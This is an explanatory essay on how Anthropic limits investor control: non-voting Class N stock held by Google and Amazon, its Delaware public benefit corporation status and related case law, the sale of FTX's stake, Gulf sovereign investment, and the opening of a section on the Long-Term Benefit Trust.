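# Limits on investor control at Anthropic: the Long-Term Benefit Trust, public-benefit status and the non-voting stakes of Google and Amazon

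## How investors gain power over a company, and how Anthropic's case differs

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, Daniela Amodei, its president, and five colleagues founded it in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Training and running such models takes enormous amounts of computing power, so the company has raised very large sums from investors. Investors who supply that much money normally get a large say in how a company is run, but Anthropic's founders wanted to raise it without giving up control.

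The founders' reasons came partly from their view of AI. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design one of the company's main safeguards, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders thought AI might soon become immensely powerful and that outside laws did not yet constrain the companies building it. The founders also thought that a company could lead on safety only if it led commercially, so they never planned to do without investors. Instead, they turned to the corporate law of Delaware, the US state where Anthropic is incorporated, which gives founders wide freedom to separate investment from voting rights.

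### From $124 million to $141 billion

Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, a $124 million sale of shares known as the Series A, on 28 May 2021. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). The other backers included James McClave of Infotech, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. None of them sold Anthropic computing power or competed with it.

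The next round was nearly five times as large, at $580 million according to an EA Forum entry. Anthropic named Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as its lead investor. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) raised $13 billion in its Series F. The Series H, which Anthropic (2026) announced in May 2026, raised $65 billion.

Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), which draws on the registration statement that Anthropic filed before listing its shares. That is more than 1,100 times the $124 million round of less than five and a half years earlier, though this compares a cumulative total with a single round. The total leaves out whatever the listing raised in November, because Mowshowitz was writing on 28 October. The four rounds above add up to about $78.7 billion. The other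 $62 billion or so presumably came from the rounds in between and from strategic investors, meaning investors that are also suppliers, customers, distributors or competitors. Amazon alone put in $8.0 billion between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares on agreed terms, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

### What could the investor decide, block or only urge?

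A Delaware company's board of directors manages the business or directs those who do, unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise, according to the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter. The charter is the certificate of incorporation that a company files with the state, and it sets the classes of shares and their votes. Stockholders must also consent to some major transactions, as Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way* explains, but the board makes ordinary business decisions. An investor's power is therefore mostly the power to control or check the board.

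This suggests asking what each of Anthropic's investors could decide, what it could block, and what it could only urge. An investor can *decide* a matter if its own votes or contract rights settle it. It can *block* a matter if the company cannot lawfully go ahead without its consent. On everything else, it can only *urge*. The company can refuse, but refusing may hurt it, sometimes so badly that urging works about as well as a veto.

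According to the law textbook Open Casebook, only the board can propose a change to a company's charter, and holders of a majority of the outstanding shares must then approve it. A stockholder with 90% of the votes can therefore block a change but cannot propose one. But that stockholder can elect new directors who will propose the change it wants. A veto combined with control of the board seats amounts to a power to decide, which is why so much of Anthropic's structure concerns who elects directors.

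### The ordinary routes to control

**Votes.** Under the default rules in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, each share carries one vote, stockholders elect directors every year, and the candidates with the most votes win. If a company delays its annual meeting long enough, any stockholder can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order one. The voting rules heavily favour majorities. If a company has 100 shares and five board seats, a holder of 51 shares can cast 51 votes for each of five candidates and fill the whole board. A charter can soften this by allowing cumulative voting, which lets a holder put all its votes on a few candidates. A holder of the other 49 shares would then have 245 votes, 49 for each seat, which is enough to secure two of the five seats.

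**Board and observer seats.** Large investors in private companies usually negotiate a board seat rather than rely on a general election, often by having the charter give their class of shares the right to elect a director. If that seat falls vacant, any remaining directors elected by that class can fill it, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. One director on a board of five cannot make decisions alone. Directors also owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders, so an investor's nominee may not simply take the investor's side. An observer cannot vote but can attend board meetings and read the papers, and so is well placed to try to persuade the directors.

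**Vetoes.** Startup investors usually buy preferred stock, which ranks ahead of common stock when the company pays out money. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter allows a class of shares to have full, limited or no voting powers, and any special rights the charter grants. Investors commonly require their consent before the company sells itself, borrows heavily or issues shares that rank above theirs. These rights let investors block a decision but not make one, and they can be hard to remove. If a charter requires a larger majority for some action than the law does, only that same larger majority can repeal the requirement. Investors can also obtain vetoes by contract, since the Delaware Code now lets a company make agreements with current or prospective stockholders despite the board's general authority to manage.

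**Information.** Any stockholder, voting or not, may demand to inspect certain records, including board minutes and the materials that directors received for their decisions. The stockholder must make the demand under oath and for a purpose reasonably related to their interest as a stockholder, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. To get specific records beyond the statutory list, a stockholder generally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. A director's right of inspection is much broader, and the company bears the burden of showing that the director's purpose is improper. This is one reason investors value a board seat even when their director will usually be outvoted. Information gives an investor no control by itself, but it can help them time their demands, for example when the company is running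 short of cash.

A lender ordinarily has no vote. Its power comes from the loan agreement, which may forbid the company to borrow more or sell important assets, and from the right to demand repayment if the company breaks the terms. Delaware law also allows a charter to give noteholders votes and inspection rights as if they were stockholders, though most lenders don't ask for that much. A convertible note can turn into shares, and the power its holder then gains depends mainly on the kind of shares.

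A company that spends more than it earns has to raise more money, and investors can refuse to fund the next round or attach conditions. They don't need a contractual right to do this. Strictly speaking, they can only urge the company to act, but when it has three months of cash left, this gives them more influence than a board seat. Their influence weakens when other investors are willing to fund the company, and Anthropic has rarely lacked willing investors.

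### Economic interest and voting power

Most of these routes depend on an investment carrying votes, which it need not do. A holder's *economic interest* is its share of the company's value, while its *voting power* is its share of the votes on matters put to stockholders. Suppose a company's founders own 60 voting shares and the company sells 40 more to an investor.

| What happens | Investor's economic interest | Investor's voting power |
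|---|---|---|
| The investor buys 40 voting shares | 40% | 40% |
| The 40 shares are non-voting instead | 40% | 0% |
| The investor buys 100 more non-voting shares | 70% | 0% |
| The investor sells all 140 to an outsider, and they become voting shares on the sale | 0% (outsider: 70%) | 0% (outsider: 70%) |

In the third row, the investor would receive $700 million if the whole company sold for $1 billion, yet the founders, with 30% of the value, would cast every vote. An investor can keep putting money into non-voting shares without ever gaining a vote. But if the restriction depends on who owns the shares, as in the fourth row, selling them can restore the votes.

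Some companies tie a share's votes to who holds it. In a case about the dating company Bumble, Laster, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, upheld a charter that gives each share one vote, or ten if the founder or the investment firm Blackstone holds it. Anthropic uses the same idea to withhold votes. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Class N stock, held mainly by strategic business partners, with the same economic rights as the publicly traded Class A but no votes "except as otherwise required by law". Class N shares generally convert into Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated party. The partner can therefore get the full market price for its shares, because the buyer receives ordinary voting stock, but it cannot use those votes itself.

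### What "non-voting" means in Delaware

The words "except as otherwise required by law" refer to a small but real protection. A charter may strip shares of their vote on any corporate matter whatsoever, with one exception. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, the holders of a class vote separately on certain charter amendments even if their shares otherwise carry no votes. Three kinds of amendment trigger this class vote:

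- a change in the number of shares of the class that the company may issue
- a change in the shares' par value, a nominal figure in the charter
- a change to the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of the class that affects it adversely

A company can opt out of the first in its charter. The third matters most, and its scope depends on what counts as a right of the class.

In January 2024, Delaware's Supreme Court took a narrow view of when non-voting stockholders are entitled to a class vote on a charter amendment. In 2022, Fox Corporation and Snap had amended their charters so that stockholders could no longer recover damages from officers for careless decisions. Neither company asked its non-voting stockholders to approve the change. Some of them sued, arguing that stockholders have three basic powers, to vote, to sell and to sue, and that the companies had taken away part of the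 third. Chief Justice Seitz (2024) ruled against them in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation*. The court held that the class vote protects the rights that the charter gives to a class as such, including the default rules that the statute writes into every charter. The ability to sue officers comes with owning any stock, so limiting it did not require a class vote. The lower court had seen considerable merit in the stockholders' reading of the statute's plain words but considered itself bound by precedent.

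Those precedents are harsher than the Fox and Snap dispute. In *Dickey Clay* (1942), a company increased the amount of a senior class of stock that had to be retired before common stockholders could receive any dividend. Holders of most of the common shares voted against the change. The court held that common stockholders had no right to a separate vote, because the amendment worsened their relative position without changing the terms of their own shares. In *Orban* (1993), common stockholders lost on the same reasoning after a new issue of preferred stock reduced their voting power.

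By this reasoning, holders of Anthropic's Class N stock would probably get a class vote on an amendment that cut their dividends below those of Class A or cancelled their right to convert on a sale. They would probably get no class vote if the company created a new class that ranked ahead of theirs. Because only the board can propose an amendment, the class vote lets them block a change but not propose one. They keep the other rights of any stockholder, such as inspecting records for a proper purpose or asking a court to order an overdue annual meeting, though they could not vote for directors at that meeting.

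### Where Anthropic departs from the pattern

In an ordinary startup, an investor with enough money can go from urging decisions to blocking them, and then to making them, by buying more shares. Anthropic has removed most of an investor's ability to buy the power to block or make decisions. Its largest commercial partners hold non-voting shares. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors, and since the listing a single share held by the founders has carried 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Investors cannot change either arrangement by buying more stock on the market.

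None of this limits investors' power to withhold money. That power looked weak in October 2026 because, by Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion on hand. But Luis Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power in the company's amended filing, nearly seven times that cash. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. At the third quarter's pace, the commitments would take all of Anthropic's revenue for about thirteen years. Revenue may cover most of them if it keeps growing quickly, but if growth stalls, Anthropic will have to ask investors or lenders for very large sums, and they could ask for a say in the company in return.

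## Public benefit corporation status: what stockholders can and cannot demand

Investors who cannot outvote a board can still sue its members, and in an ordinary company the threat of a suit pushes directors towards profit. Anthropic weakened that threat by organising as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Delaware first allowed PBCs in 2013. For the next thirteen years, no court ruled directly on what the form requires of directors, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026). All three are partners at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises Anthropic.

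### The purpose and the three interests

A public benefit corporation must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. In its 2021 charter, Anthropic promised to develop advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to the programmer Willison (2026), who cites copies that Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the state. The company later reworded this, and its registration statement gives the purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...".

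That wording gives the board a lot of discretion. Directors could cite it to justify holding a model back, or releasing the same model quickly to keep the commercial lead that the founders think safety depends on.

Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter tells directors to manage the company in a way that balances:

- the stockholders' pecuniary interests
- the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct
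- the public benefit named in the charter

Directors of an ordinary corporation must try to maximise its long-term value for stockholders, and may favour employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end. In a public benefit corporation (PBC), directors may treat serving the public's interests as an end in itself. Nathan Cook, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, draws this contrast in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.* (2026), the first ruling on PBC directors' duties.

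Directors must balance the three interests, but the Code does not weight or rank them. A board could put safety first in one decision and revenue first in the next. PBC status therefore permits directors to give up profit but does not require them to give up any.

### How the law protects directors

Section 365 also protects directors when someone challenges the balance they struck. A director meets their duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision was "both informed and disinterested" and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook read the last phrase as a test for waste. Delaware courts almost never find waste, because the company would have to get literally nothing for what it gave.

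*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes this protection as a statutory version of the business judgment rule. Under that rule, Delaware courts ordinarily defer to informed decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a PBC director a conflict, unless it would also do so in an ordinary corporation. This matters at Anthropic, where two of the founders sit on the board.

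Directors also have protection against paying damages. Many charters spare directors from damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under the Delaware Code, a PBC director's failure to balance the three interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for this purpose unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Even directors who never tried to balance the interests would probably owe no damages, though a stockholder might still persuade a court to block their decision.

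### Who can sue

The public benefit stated in Anthropic's charter does not give its directors a duty to members of the public. A person harmed by a Claude model could not sue the directors for failing to weigh that person's interests, though they might have a claim under another law.

Only stockholders can bring that suit, and Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. According to Open Casebook, an ordinary corporation has no such minimum for derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf.

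For any listed company worth more than $100 million, the $2 million test is easier to meet. In a company worth $1 trillion, 2% of the shares would cost $20 billion. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore opened these suits to far more holders. The Code bases both tests on shares owned and does not mention votes, so holders of the non-voting Class N stock could apparently sue too.

A charity that cared about AI safety could in principle buy $2 million of Anthropic stock and sue the board for neglecting the public. But the directors would have the same protections against the charity as against a hedge fund that wanted more profit.

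At least every two years, a Delaware public benefit corporation must give its stockholders a statement of its objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, and facts about its progress. The board chooses the objectives and the standards. Many other states require outside evaluations and public annual reports, while Delaware leaves both optional, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020). Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society (Ortutay, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, doubted that people immersed in Silicon Valley would even ask the right questions.

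### If directors delay a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic's board holds back a finished model for six months because tests show it could help people attack power grids. The delay costs $5 billion in revenue, and a fund that owns 3% of the company sues the directors.

If Anthropic were an ordinary corporation, the fund would argue that the directors had sacrificed stockholders' money for the good of strangers, but it would probably lose. The directors would answer that a disaster would ruin the company's reputation, so caution served its long-term value. That answer is plausible for Anthropic. Stavros Gadinis (2026) observes in *Berkeley Law professor* that its biggest clients include banks, insurers and drugmakers that pay for trust and predictability. A court would be unlikely to second-guess the directors' answer. The fund's best hope would be to find minutes in which the directors admitted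 that the delay would cost stockholders money even in the long run, and that they chose it for humanity's sake.

In a PBC, the same minutes would help the directors by showing that the board weighed the public's interests. The fund would need facts suggesting that the directors had a conflict of interest, failed to inform themselves, or wasted the company's assets. A complaint about poor revenue forecasts would probably not be enough. Cook reasoned that plaintiffs who call a PBC's directors uninformed must address all three interests, not only the stockholders' financial interest. Greco and Guarnera therefore advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered each one.

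Public benefit status would therefore change the outcome of few lawsuits over delayed models. It mainly affects what directors can safely write down and say to one another. Directors of an ordinary corporation need a business reason for caution, or at least something they can present as one, whereas Anthropic's directors can give their real reason even if it isn't commercial.

The same protection would apply if the board had seen the test results and released the model anyway because it wanted the $5 billion. A stockholder who sued on the public's behalf would probably lose too.

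### If directors sell the company

The difference is larger when a board sells control of the company. Under a doctrine named after the 1986 *Revlon* case, the directors of an ordinary corporation must then seek the best price reasonably available. If one bidder offers $100 a share and plans to scrap the company's safety testing, while another offers $90 and would keep it, an ordinary board generally has to take the $100. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, wrote in a 2014 article that Cook quotes that a board in that position cannot consider which bidder would be the more responsible steward.

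Gadinis gave Ortutay the example of Twitter. Its directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties. The board of a public benefit corporation could have weighed its doubts about Musk against the price he offered.

Cook's ruling of 29 July 2026 confirmed this in a case about a much smaller company. The terms of its debt required MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, to hold at least $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already owned 25.5% of its common stock and held nearly $109 million of its debt. The day before the deadline, they offered $20 million in new financing on condition that they could convert the old debt into shares, which would raise their stake to nearly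 85%. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, 85% below the $15.50 at which MPower had last raised money, in 2021.

MPower's board gave the decision on the deal to three directors with no stake in it, who hired their own lawyers and a financial adviser to look for better offers. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote. The company never held one, and the three directors approved the deal. Stockholders with nearly 30% of the common stock then sued.

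Cook dismissed the case. He held that PBC directors have no duty to get the best price, because a duty to pursue price alone would contradict their duty to balance three interests. The plaintiffs had conceded that the three directors were independent. They had complained only about the search for better offers, which concerned stockholders' money, and had not addressed the other two interests. Cook also dismissed the claim that the funds had assisted a breach of duty, since there was no breach.

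When an ordinary board sells control, judges review its conduct more closely than usual and ask whether it acted reasonably. Cook thought judges might also ask whether a PBC's board had balanced the three interests within a reasonable range, but did not need to decide. Frederick Alexander and co-authors had suggested in 2014 that courts might keep testing whether a board got enough total value, but defer to it on how to divide that value between stockholders and the public. If a board accepted $50 a share instead of $100, a stockholder's suit would almost certainly fail under the waste test alone, but a judge applying a reasonableness test might well reject the price. Delaware's Supreme Court could also take a different view from Cook's.

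The MPower case shows that PBC status does not always protect a company from investor control. The deal gave the two funds the right to appoint seven directors, and the company needed their consent to issue shares, borrow or replace managers. MPower accepted these terms because it was short of cash. PBC law then made it harder for the other stockholders to object, because it protects a board's decisions from stockholders' lawsuits, including a decision to give a lender control of the company. If Anthropic needed money that badly, its PBC status would not stop its board from accepting similar terms.

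### Dropping the status

A PBC can become an ordinary corporation by amending its charter. Until 2020, converting in either direction required the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding shares. House Bill 341, which Delaware's governor signed on 16 July 2020, lowered that threshold to a majority, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020). In a company with 100 voting shares, blocking a conversion used to take 34 shares and now takes 50.

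The law made the same change for mergers that turn PBC shares into ordinary shares or the reverse, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains. For conversions by charter amendment, it also removed appraisal rights, which let stockholders who object to a change have a court value their shares and make the company buy them out.

The amendments made the status easier to adopt and to abandon. Veeva Systems, a software company that went public as an ordinary corporation in 2013, became a PBC in 2021. Anthropic, founded the same year, has never had the protection of the old two-thirds rule.

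A charter can still require more than the statutory majority. If Anthropic's does not, the founders' 50.1% of general votes would be enough to approve dropping PBC status. Outside investors could not drop it without the founders' votes and a proposal from the board, most of which the Trust elects. The founders and the Trust therefore protect Anthropic's PBC status more than Delaware's PBC law does.

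### Is the status worth anything by itself?

When it announced the Trust, Anthropic itself pointed out that PBC status gives directors "legal latitude" not to put stockholders' financial interests first, but does not make them accountable to anyone besides stockholders. Normally only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock, so directors are still pushed to put those financial interests first. If the holders who control the board want profit, they can replace a director who delays a model without having to sue.

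On this view, public benefit status is weak unless whoever controls the board cares about the company's public benefit purpose. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Fried, whose paper on corporate "mission guardians" was covered in Fortune (2026), argues that this did not solve OpenAI's underlying problem.

Defenders of the form can reply that it protects directors chosen by someone other than investors. If the Trust elected directors to an ordinary corporation, they would owe the usual duty to maximise stockholders' value, and a stockholder could sue them for openly doing what the Trust had chosen them to do. PBC status removes most of that risk, and the Trust removes much of the risk that investors will replace them. Gadinis describes the combination as a shield against market pressure but thinks it does little to ensure that outsiders learn of the company's failures.

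This reply is legally convincing, but it has little practical record to support it. The listed PBCs that Ortutay names, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic. MPower's directors were trying to keep their company solvent, so the case did not test a board that knowingly gave up profit for its mission.

This protection also covers directors who serve the mission badly. Fried and co-authors warn of a "Ben & Jerry's risk", named after the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could override it to protect the brand's social mission. Fried and co-authors argue that such directors may harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they intended. In a Delaware PBC, a stockholder who sued them would have to show that they were uninformed, conflicted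 or wasteful, not just that they were wrong about the mission.

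## FTX and the Gulf funds: taking money while withholding influence

Public benefit status limits what stockholders can win in court, but it does not affect who they are. A private company can choose its stockholders and which rights to sell them. Anthropic had reason to make both choices carefully with FTX and the sovereign wealth funds of the Persian Gulf. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, agreed to invest about $500 million and went bankrupt thirteen months later. A jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud in 2023. The Gulf funds invest on behalf of authoritarian governments.

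### What FTX's money bought

FTX provided most of the money in Anthropic's 2022 Series B round, but the deal was older. An FTX affiliate, Alameda Research Ventures (later renamed Clifton Bay Investments), invested through an M-SAFE contract dated 5 October 2021, according to Clifton Bay's *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), which FTX's bankruptcy estate filed in court. In a SAFE, the investor pays now and usually receives shares when the company next sells stock at a fixed price, and normally has no vote until then. The affiliate eventually held Series B preferred stock.

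The court papers don't show whether that stock carried votes. Its holders were subject to a voting agreement, a contract in which stockholders usually promise to back certain board candidates, which would make more sense if the shares could vote. But according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the company's charter also provided for non-voting preferred stock, which did not count in stockholder votes on the Trust's powers. Some or all of the Series B may have been non-voting, and a holder of such shares might still sign a voting agreement in case they later gained votes. The estate's sale agreement mentions no board seat, so FTX probably had none to pass on, though we can't tell from this whether Bankman-Fried ever asked for one.

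Even with voting shares, FTX would have had little power over Anthropic. In February 2024 its estate put the stake at 7.84%, according to The Block. That is too little to elect a director or block an ordinary charter amendment without other shareholders' support.

FTX was much stronger within its own series. It supplied about $500 million of a $580 million round, so if every investor paid the same price, it held about 86% of the Series B shares. When an amendment harms only one series, Delaware law gives that series its own vote, even if its shares are non-voting. FTX could therefore have blocked an amendment that singled out the Series B for worse terms, but it could not have used this veto to influence how Anthropic trained or released its models.

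### How the estate sold the stake

When FTX and its affiliates filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, the bankruptcy estate became the first outsider to take over the stake. It held the shares for the next sixteen months for the benefit of FTX's creditors, and John Ray III, who ran the estate, had a duty to raise as much money for them as he could. If FTX had held a board seat, Ray might have gained a say in choosing one of Anthropic's directors, with no reason to care about anything except the share price.

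In February 2024 the estate asked the court for permission to sell the shares by auction or privately. It blacked out the price it wanted, arguing that publishing the figure could discourage higher offers. The court approved the sale procedures on 29 February. By 22 March the estate had an agreement to sell 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers at $30.0045 each, or about $884 million in total. FTX had paid about $500 million for its whole stake.

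| Buyer | Shares | Cost | Part of the shares sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund | 16.7 million | $500 million | 57% |
| Jane Street, a trading firm | 3.3 million | $100 million | 11% |
| Funds managed by Fidelity | 1.5 million | $45 million | 5% |
| HOF Capital, a venture capital firm | 1.0 million | $30 million | 3% |
| The other 20 buyers | 7.0 million | $209 million | 24% |

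The smaller buyers included the Ford Foundation, which took $5 million worth, and an individual, Craig Falls, who took $20 million worth.

Because Mubadala was buying most of the shares on offer, it could act for all the buyers under the sale contract, for example by agreeing with the estate to cancel the deal. It gained no comparable power at Anthropic. Its purchase came to at most about 49% of even the Series B shares, again assuming everyone in the 2022 round paid the same price. Splitting up FTX's block therefore probably left no single buyer with FTX's veto.

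The estate wanted the best price, and until the court approved the sale, it could cut existing buyers' allocations to make room for higher bidders. But it could not sell the shares on price alone. The transfer papers for each buyer included Anthropic's consent. Buyers also had to complete a questionnaire, meet legal wealth tests, and state that they were investing for themselves and did not plan an unlawful resale.

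FTX's bankruptcy sale left Anthropic's restrictions on transfer in place, although such sales can remove other parties' claims on the property. Each buyer also accepted the "obligations and limitations of Seller" under Anthropic's charter, bylaws and investor agreements. Any limit on FTX's rights therefore applied to the buyers too, unless those documents ended it when the shares were sold, as the terms of Class N stock now generally do.

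The stake went only to outside buyers whom Anthropic had accepted, on terms it had largely written. The company received none of the $884 million, but it had a say in who replaced a disgraced investor, which many companies in its position would have wanted more than the money.

### Choosing investors as a limit on control

Anthropic used that say to keep out at least one government. On 22 March 2024, the date of the sale agreement, CNBC reported that the company had ruled out Saudi investors, and one of its anonymous sources said executives had cited national security, according to The Block. PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors* reports that other sovereign wealth funds had also shown interest. Anthropic accepted Abu Dhabi, another Gulf monarchy, as the largest buyer in the same sale. National security may well have been a good reason to refuse Saudi Arabia,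 but it does not by itself explain why Abu Dhabi was acceptable.

Vetting can keep out investors who would cause trouble later. It offers protection that share terms don't, because a non-voting investor can still use their position as a stockholder to sue, demand records or embarrass the company. But once an investor has been admitted, vetting gives the company no further control over them, except when they want to sell.

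It is also hard to apply to pooled money. Four of the 24 buyers in 2024 were vehicles linked to Forge and Hiive, which run marketplaces for shares in private companies. Such vehicles typically combine money from many people, and a company that consents to the vehicle may know little about the people behind it.

As demand for its shares grew, Anthropic publicly insisted on its right to choose its shareholders. In a notice about unauthorised sales, Anthropic (2026) warned that any transfer of its stock, "or any interest in Anthropic stock", was void without the board's approval. The bylaws applied this rule to both common and preferred shares. A buyer who lacked approval could lose their money and never become a stockholder.

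### The July 2025 memo

In the summer of 2025, Dario Amodei told staff in an internal Slack message, which WIRED obtained, that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the dilemma "troubling, but potentially unavoidable".

Amodei acknowledged that the Gulf investments would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, and called this "a real downside". But he argued that Anthropic needed the capital to stay competitive, according to The American Bazaar's summary. He also thought it would be very hard to run a business on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success".

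This last step is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic's critics don't need so strict a principle. Almost no large company could follow it, since anyone can profit from a company by owning a fund that owns its shares. But critics could ask Anthropic to refuse direct investment from a short list of governments. By CNBC's account, it had refused such investment from Saudi Arabia sixteen months earlier. FTX still found buyers for its stake.

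The claim that Anthropic needed the money is harder to judge. Its valuation was $61.5 billion in March 2025 and had reached $965 billion about a year later, according to Fortune (2026). A $10 billion investment would have bought about 14% of the company at the earlier valuation and about 1% at the later one. Anthropic therefore had much more to lose by turning away a large investor in 2025 than it would have had in 2026. It might have managed without the Gulf funds, since in October 2026 it still had most of the money it had ever raised. But Amodei could not have known in July 2025 how eager other investors would become.

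The rise in value also increased the admitted downside of enriching authoritarian governments. An investor who bought in March 2025 would have seen the company's valuation grow nearly sixteenfold, though new share issues would have diluted their stake. Mubadala had bought a year earlier. If enriching such governments is a harm, withholding votes does not reduce it.

Press criticism focused on the change of position. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted the memo with Anthropic's founding commitment to ethical development, and The Decoder compared it with Amodei's earlier argument that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. A defender could answer that the two positions are consistent, because a fund that earns a return but has no control over what Anthropic builds or whom it sells to does not set any terms. This defence depends on whether an investor without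 control can still have influence.

### How an investor without votes gains leverage

A Gulf fund without votes can still withhold its next investment, and it may not have to threaten to. Suppose a fund invests $1 billion in Anthropic and says it might invest $5 billion next year, while Anthropic's managers are deciding whether to argue publicly against selling advanced AI chips to that fund's government. Even if the fund never raises the issue, the managers know that speaking out could lose Anthropic the $5 billion, and they may stay quiet.

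This kind of influence is hard to detect because outsiders cannot see the arguments a company decides not to make. It can also grow with each funding round, because a company that has planned its spending around a fund's continued support has more to lose by offending the fund than one that never took its money.

A fund's leverage also depends on how much it has promised. In a $65 billion round, other investors could probably replace a fund that had promised $1 billion, but one that had promised $20 billion could ask for a great deal, particularly if it waited until shortly before the round closed. Investors that also supply computing power could threaten to withhold that as well. Anthropic could limit the danger by taking small amounts from many funds and refusing conditions from all of them. But the more it needs Gulf money to compete, the harder it becomes to refuse the conditions attached.

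The lack of a vote is therefore poor evidence that Gulf investors couldn't change Anthropic's decisions, though none of this proves that they did. The risk of influence was smaller in 2024, because Mubadala paid FTX's estate and Anthropic's budget did not depend on the purchase. Under the 2025 policy, the money went to Anthropic itself, which might then want more.

### Did Anthropic relax its policy?

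Anthropic did change its position on whose money to accept, though less suddenly than coverage of the memo suggested. An Abu Dhabi state fund had agreed to buy $500 million of Anthropic stock well before July 2025, but now Anthropic was seeking such money for its own use. Qatar's sovereign fund invested again in the $65 billion round of 2026, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. By June 2026, Fortune's list of the company's backers included sovereign funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi but none from Saudi Arabia, so the 2024 exclusion may still have been in force.

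It is less certain that Anthropic ever had a policy of denying votes to Gulf funds. Google and Amazon took non-voting stakes, but both are strategic investors, and a sovereign fund that only invests money is not obviously one. Some Gulf funds may therefore hold ordinary voting shares. According to Anthropic, all the shares offered in its November 2026 listing were voting Class A stock. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported on the gains of MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed technology investor. If MGX bought any shares in the offering, those shares came with votes.

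Those votes would give it little influence against the founders' majority and the Trust's board seats. Anthropic could be less strict about who held its stock because it had made the holders' votes matter less.

The listing also ended most of Anthropic's power to choose its shareholders. The company can refuse to sell new shares privately to a government it distrusts, but it does not approve trades on a stock exchange. A Saudi fund of the kind it turned away in 2024 can now ordinarily buy the same voting shares on Nasdaq as anyone else.

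## The Long-Term Benefit Trust and its power to elect directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees, elects most of Anthropic's directors. Investors who buy the company's shares on Nasdaq have no vote on those directors.

The idea for the trust dates from Anthropic's founding. According to the company, its 2021 Series A documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that was not due to elect its first director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic redesigned the committee with advisers from Wilson Sonsini, Yale and Harvard, whose job included looking for ways someone could get around the structure.

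### A trust with a purpose instead of beneficiaries

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a *purpose trust*, a form that Delaware law allows, in which trustees manage property to achieve a stated aim. Its aim matches Anthropic's own. As Morley and colleagues explain, the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. In an ordinary trust, by contrast, the trustees hold property for particular people. If they hold a house for a child and sell it to pay their own debts, the child can sue them.

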